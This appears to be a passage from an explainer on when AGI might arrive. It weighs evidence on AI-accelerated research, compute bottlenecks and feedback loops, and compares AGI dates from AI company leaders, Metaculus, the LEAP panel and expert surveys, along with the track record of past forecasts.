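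This dispute also affects whether the past year is evidence against a compute bottleneck. Some economists expect extra research labour to achieve little unless compute grows equally fast. Davidson thinks the past year has refuted the strong version of that view, because progress roughly doubled while only labour accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments accelerated too, that argument fails. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how much compute its experiments used each quarter.

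Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible. Some methods only show their value at large scale, as the transformer's growing advantage over older networks suggests, and AI researchers can't discover those with small experiments, however many researchers there are. METR reported no bottleneck that would soon stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason to doubt that using AI to do research already gives a company a decisive advantage. Many people had stopped counting DeepMind as a leading company, and its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Yet its Gemini 4 models caught up with rivals on many benchmarks. Tadepalli argues that if the advantage were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. DeepMind could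 have caught up through its large supply of compute, so its recovery is only suggestive evidence.

### Would the speed-up feed on itself?

For progress to keep accelerating without more compute, each improvement in AI must cause at least an equally large further improvement. Diminishing returns make this difficult. In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

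In the simplest version of such a loop, that means each gain causes a further gain 10% to 20% as large, so the total is only 1.11 to 1.25 times the original gain. Naam wrote before METR's report, and an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 would point to a considerably stronger loop than he measured. Davidson raised his estimate of the loop's strength after the report but thinks it could still turn out either way.

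AGI could come years sooner even if the loop never sustains itself. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast without runaway acceleration. At the fastest growth in compute considered earlier, two more leaps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take until mid-2032. If progress were twice as fast, they would take until autumn 2029. The speedup would matter even more if growth in the supply of chips slowed after 2028, since better methods would then have to provide most of the progress.

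### From automated research to AGI

A Superhuman AI Researcher would be superhuman at one profession, AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the remaining progress toward a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as more AI research, which the new researchers would do quickly. Tadepalli points out that people who expect AGI to take decades usually dispute this assumption. They think progress in other fields depends on collecting data from those fields, and METR's report has no evidence about that. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on them tracks broader ability.

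AI's work on AI research probably shortens the wait for some missing abilities more than for others. Long-term memory looks like a problem that AI researchers could solve with computers alone. But judging whether a treatment plan or a new manager will work out requires feedback from hospitals and offices, some of which takes years to arrive however fast the research goes.

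## What dates do forecasters and AI companies give, and how accurate have they been?

AI company leaders expect AGI before 2030 or suggest it has already arrived. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect it in the early 2030s, and the median date in the largest expert surveys is around 2050. Counted from the end of 2026, the 5-to-20-year range runs from 2031 to 2046, so the company leaders' dates fall before it and the survey medians just after it.

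Over the past 18 months, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. This is a reason to suspect that the latest dates for AGI are too late, but we can't tell from it by how much.

### What the companies expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives the clearest dates. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has also proposed a hard test for AGI, which is to train a system only on knowledge from up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

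Demis Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI hardly changed over 21 months, and the number of years he gave fell mostly because time had passed. In January 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists his statements from 2026: in April he said AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three years away.

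In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to have an official date, and expresses scepticism about that date.

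The deadline is now months away. Claude has arguably reached that level in mathematics, since Levent Alpöge used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. But Anthropic's forecast also covers computer science, and METR judged this autumn that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. The forecast will probably miss, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a later date in January 2025, when he expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years.

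OpenAI no longer gives a date for AGI. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman had called it an "irrelevant marketing term" a few days earlier. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reports objections from Australian specialists, but without a definition of AGI it is hard to show that either side is wrong.

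A prediction from outside the companies has the same problem. Every autumn the investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report*, with predictions for the next 12 months. This year's list includes "AGI 2027", with no definition. The Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") concludes that nobody will be able to grade it (Lee, 2026). Benaich does grade his other predictions in public. Of last year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One of the three was that AI agents would account for more than 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did start buying things, but Benaich had to count the prediction as wrong because he had given a specific number.

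### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked when a commercially available system would outperform the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

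People usually quote those dates without mentioning that they are conditional. LEAP first asked how likely it was that most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80%, and the median date of 2050 assumes that they will. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (80% of 50%), and it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough because the medians may come from different people. By the same method, the experts' answers imply about a one-in-three chance of AGI by 2046.

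In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. These figures need some caution because the post doesn't specify which of Metaculus's AGI questions they come from, and it gives the median of AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 when it was 2047.

The post also lists a forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, as if it were current. Samotsvety (2023) made the forecast in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out. To count as AGI in that forecast, a system has to pass a Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine and its human competitor has wide general knowledge and can consult experts.

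| Forecaster | Date made | What has to happen | Median or central date | Other dates given | Compared with 2031–2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | Just after |
| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 | Long after |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | A system passes a very hard Turing test | 2041 | 10% by 2026, 90% by 2164 | Inside |
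| Metaculus | February 2026 | Metaculus's AGI criteria | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | Inside |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at most desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | After |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | None | Just after |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Before |
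| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | None | Before |
| Brockman | September 2026 | Undefined | Perhaps already here | None | Before |
| Benaich | October 2026 | Undefined | 2027 | None | Before |

The disagreement is smaller than the last column suggests. Someone whose median is 2047 still thinks there is almost a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2046.

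### Why the dates are decades apart

The largest gap in the table is between two answers from one survey. The dates for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they can do every occupation, are 69 years apart. They should be about the same, because occupations are made up of tasks.

Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, because companies would take many years to put capable machines to work. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Respondents more likely pictured different things. "Every task" can sound like a long list of small jobs, while the question about occupations came after questions about particular ones, such as surgeon. If one change of wording can move the median by 69 years, respondents can't have held the 2047 date very firmly either.

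Smaller changes in wording also affect the dates people give. A survey can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives within a given number of years. People tend to give later dates in response to the second question. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects like this shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, while the whole 5-to-20-year range spans only 15 years.

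The analyst's choices also affect the forecast dates. Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and combines the curves into one. Both steps involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Such choices also affect Samotsvety's much smaller forecast. Its eight members gave medians from 2034 to 2060. The group published the mean of these, 2041, but the middle value is 2038. Its 90% date of 2164 excludes two members who never reached 90% because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever being built.

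LEAP's date is late partly because its definition of AGI is so demanding. A system that beat the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but fell short in one other desk profession wouldn't count. The panel's other answers suggest that many experts expect enormous changes before any system meets the definition. The experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039.

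The form of a question can also confuse panellists. An earlier LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress best matched what had happened. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a reader objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of each scenario, and the institute agreed to correct this. The reader suspected the answers weren't probabilities at all. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if they were sure it would not be the most popular choice.

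Forecasters also base their dates on different evidence. The AI Futures Project, whose November update gave 2027 as the date for an AI that can replace human AI researchers, relies heavily on trends in time horizons and coding speed. LEAP's superforecasters expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028 but put AGI 19 years later, so they evidently don't think the ability to do longer software tasks is most of what AI still lacks. Samotsvety's forecasters started from simple rules about waiting times, then gave more weight to imagining progress year by year, including the chance of a war over Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a war, which would raise their estimate from 31% to about 37%.

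Company leaders have the advantage of having seen unreleased models, but they also raise money from people who hope AGI is near. Even without these differences in information and incentives, agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

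### How forecasters did over the past 18 months

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Todd concluded that a person would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

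The clearest miss was on time horizons. LEAP's panel expected 3 to 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already close to the panel's year-end forecast.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's forecast may have been too high, since his median for the leading companies at the end of the year was $225 billion.

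His own forecasts show how the errors arose. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year early. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Many people in AI made a worse version of this mistake. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the first reasoning models led them to expect AGI much sooner, but by the second half of 2025 they expected it later than they had before those models existed.

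Forecasters did much better on GDP and employment, where most correctly expected no large effect by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and four of them were wrong because they were too early. This seems to contradict Todd's scorecard, but the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, while Todd mostly looked at the medians of panels. The misses also vary a lot in size. Amodei wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he has since forecast AGI for the end of 2026, which is less than a month away.

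Predictions can be hard to grade even after their date has passed, so people are unlikely to agree on the day AGI arrives. *2025 in AI predictions* (2026) marks as correct a prediction that AI would still be unable to do at least four tasks on a list. A reader replied that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably already do one of the tasks, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code on request.

### Seventy years of early dates

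Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985 was one of several made between 1958 and 1970. In 1958, he and fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion 39 years later. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

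These experts had watched computers go from arithmetic to proving theorems in logic within a few years. They extrapolated from real progress but had no way of knowing how much more was needed.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger counts as wrong. Radiology is a single profession that consists largely of looking at images, a task well suited to neural networks. AGI would have to do far more kinds of work, so he was right to give his 2023 range for it with little confidence.

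This history can't show that today's early dates are wrong. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, while forecasts of later dates can't have failed yet. If AGI arrives in 2029, the researchers who said 2058 will have been wrong by 29 years. Some old forecasts are also still open. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

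Surveys provide a longer record of what researchers as a group believed:

| Survey year | Median date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 2040–2050 | 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom (2016). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* used an easier standard, machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. The next two rows come from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). From 2016 to 2022, the median forecast stayed about four decades away. It then moved 13 years closer between one survey and the next, just after ChatGPT came out.

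Individuals' forecasts changed more than the medians did. When researchers who had answered in 2016 answered again in 2019, their combined forecast for AGI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. They answered after GPT-2 came out and less than a year before GPT-3, just before language models began to improve rapidly.

### From one-year questions to a 20-year one

No one has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because the only forecasts that have resolved are those whose dates passed without it. Forecasters do have records on shorter-term questions, but Samotsvety warns that its own comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but it is also uncertain how well their record carries over to AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says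 that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of question.

A forecaster's short-term record mainly shows whether they have judged the speed of progress correctly, but predicting AGI also requires judging how much more progress is needed. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and a forecaster had assumed eight. If AGI needs 6 more doublings, it is two years away, and the forecaster expects it in four. If it needs 30, it is ten years away, and the forecaster expects it in 20. Correcting the speed halves the forecast wait in both cases, but the wait is five times as long with 30 doublings as with 6, and none of Todd's comparisons helps to choose between those numbers.

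The forecasting misses of the past 18 months also aren't independent. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so anyone who expected a return to the old pace got time horizons, programming scores and mathematics wrong largely for the same reason. It would still be reasonable to move LEAP's dates earlier, since its panellists seem to have underestimated the speed of progress, but subtracting a fixed number of years would assume that they correctly judged how much progress AGI still requires.

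Their success in forecasting GDP and employment gives some reason to trust their AGI forecasts, because LEAP defines AGI in terms of real occupations rather than test scores. This evidence is limited, though, because slow adoption can keep the economy steady even when the technology is ready.

Some of the early dates can be checked soon. Anthropic's forecast can be checked in early 2027, and Hassabis's range ends in late 2029. A median of 2050 is much harder to check, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect AGI to arrive before the median half the time.
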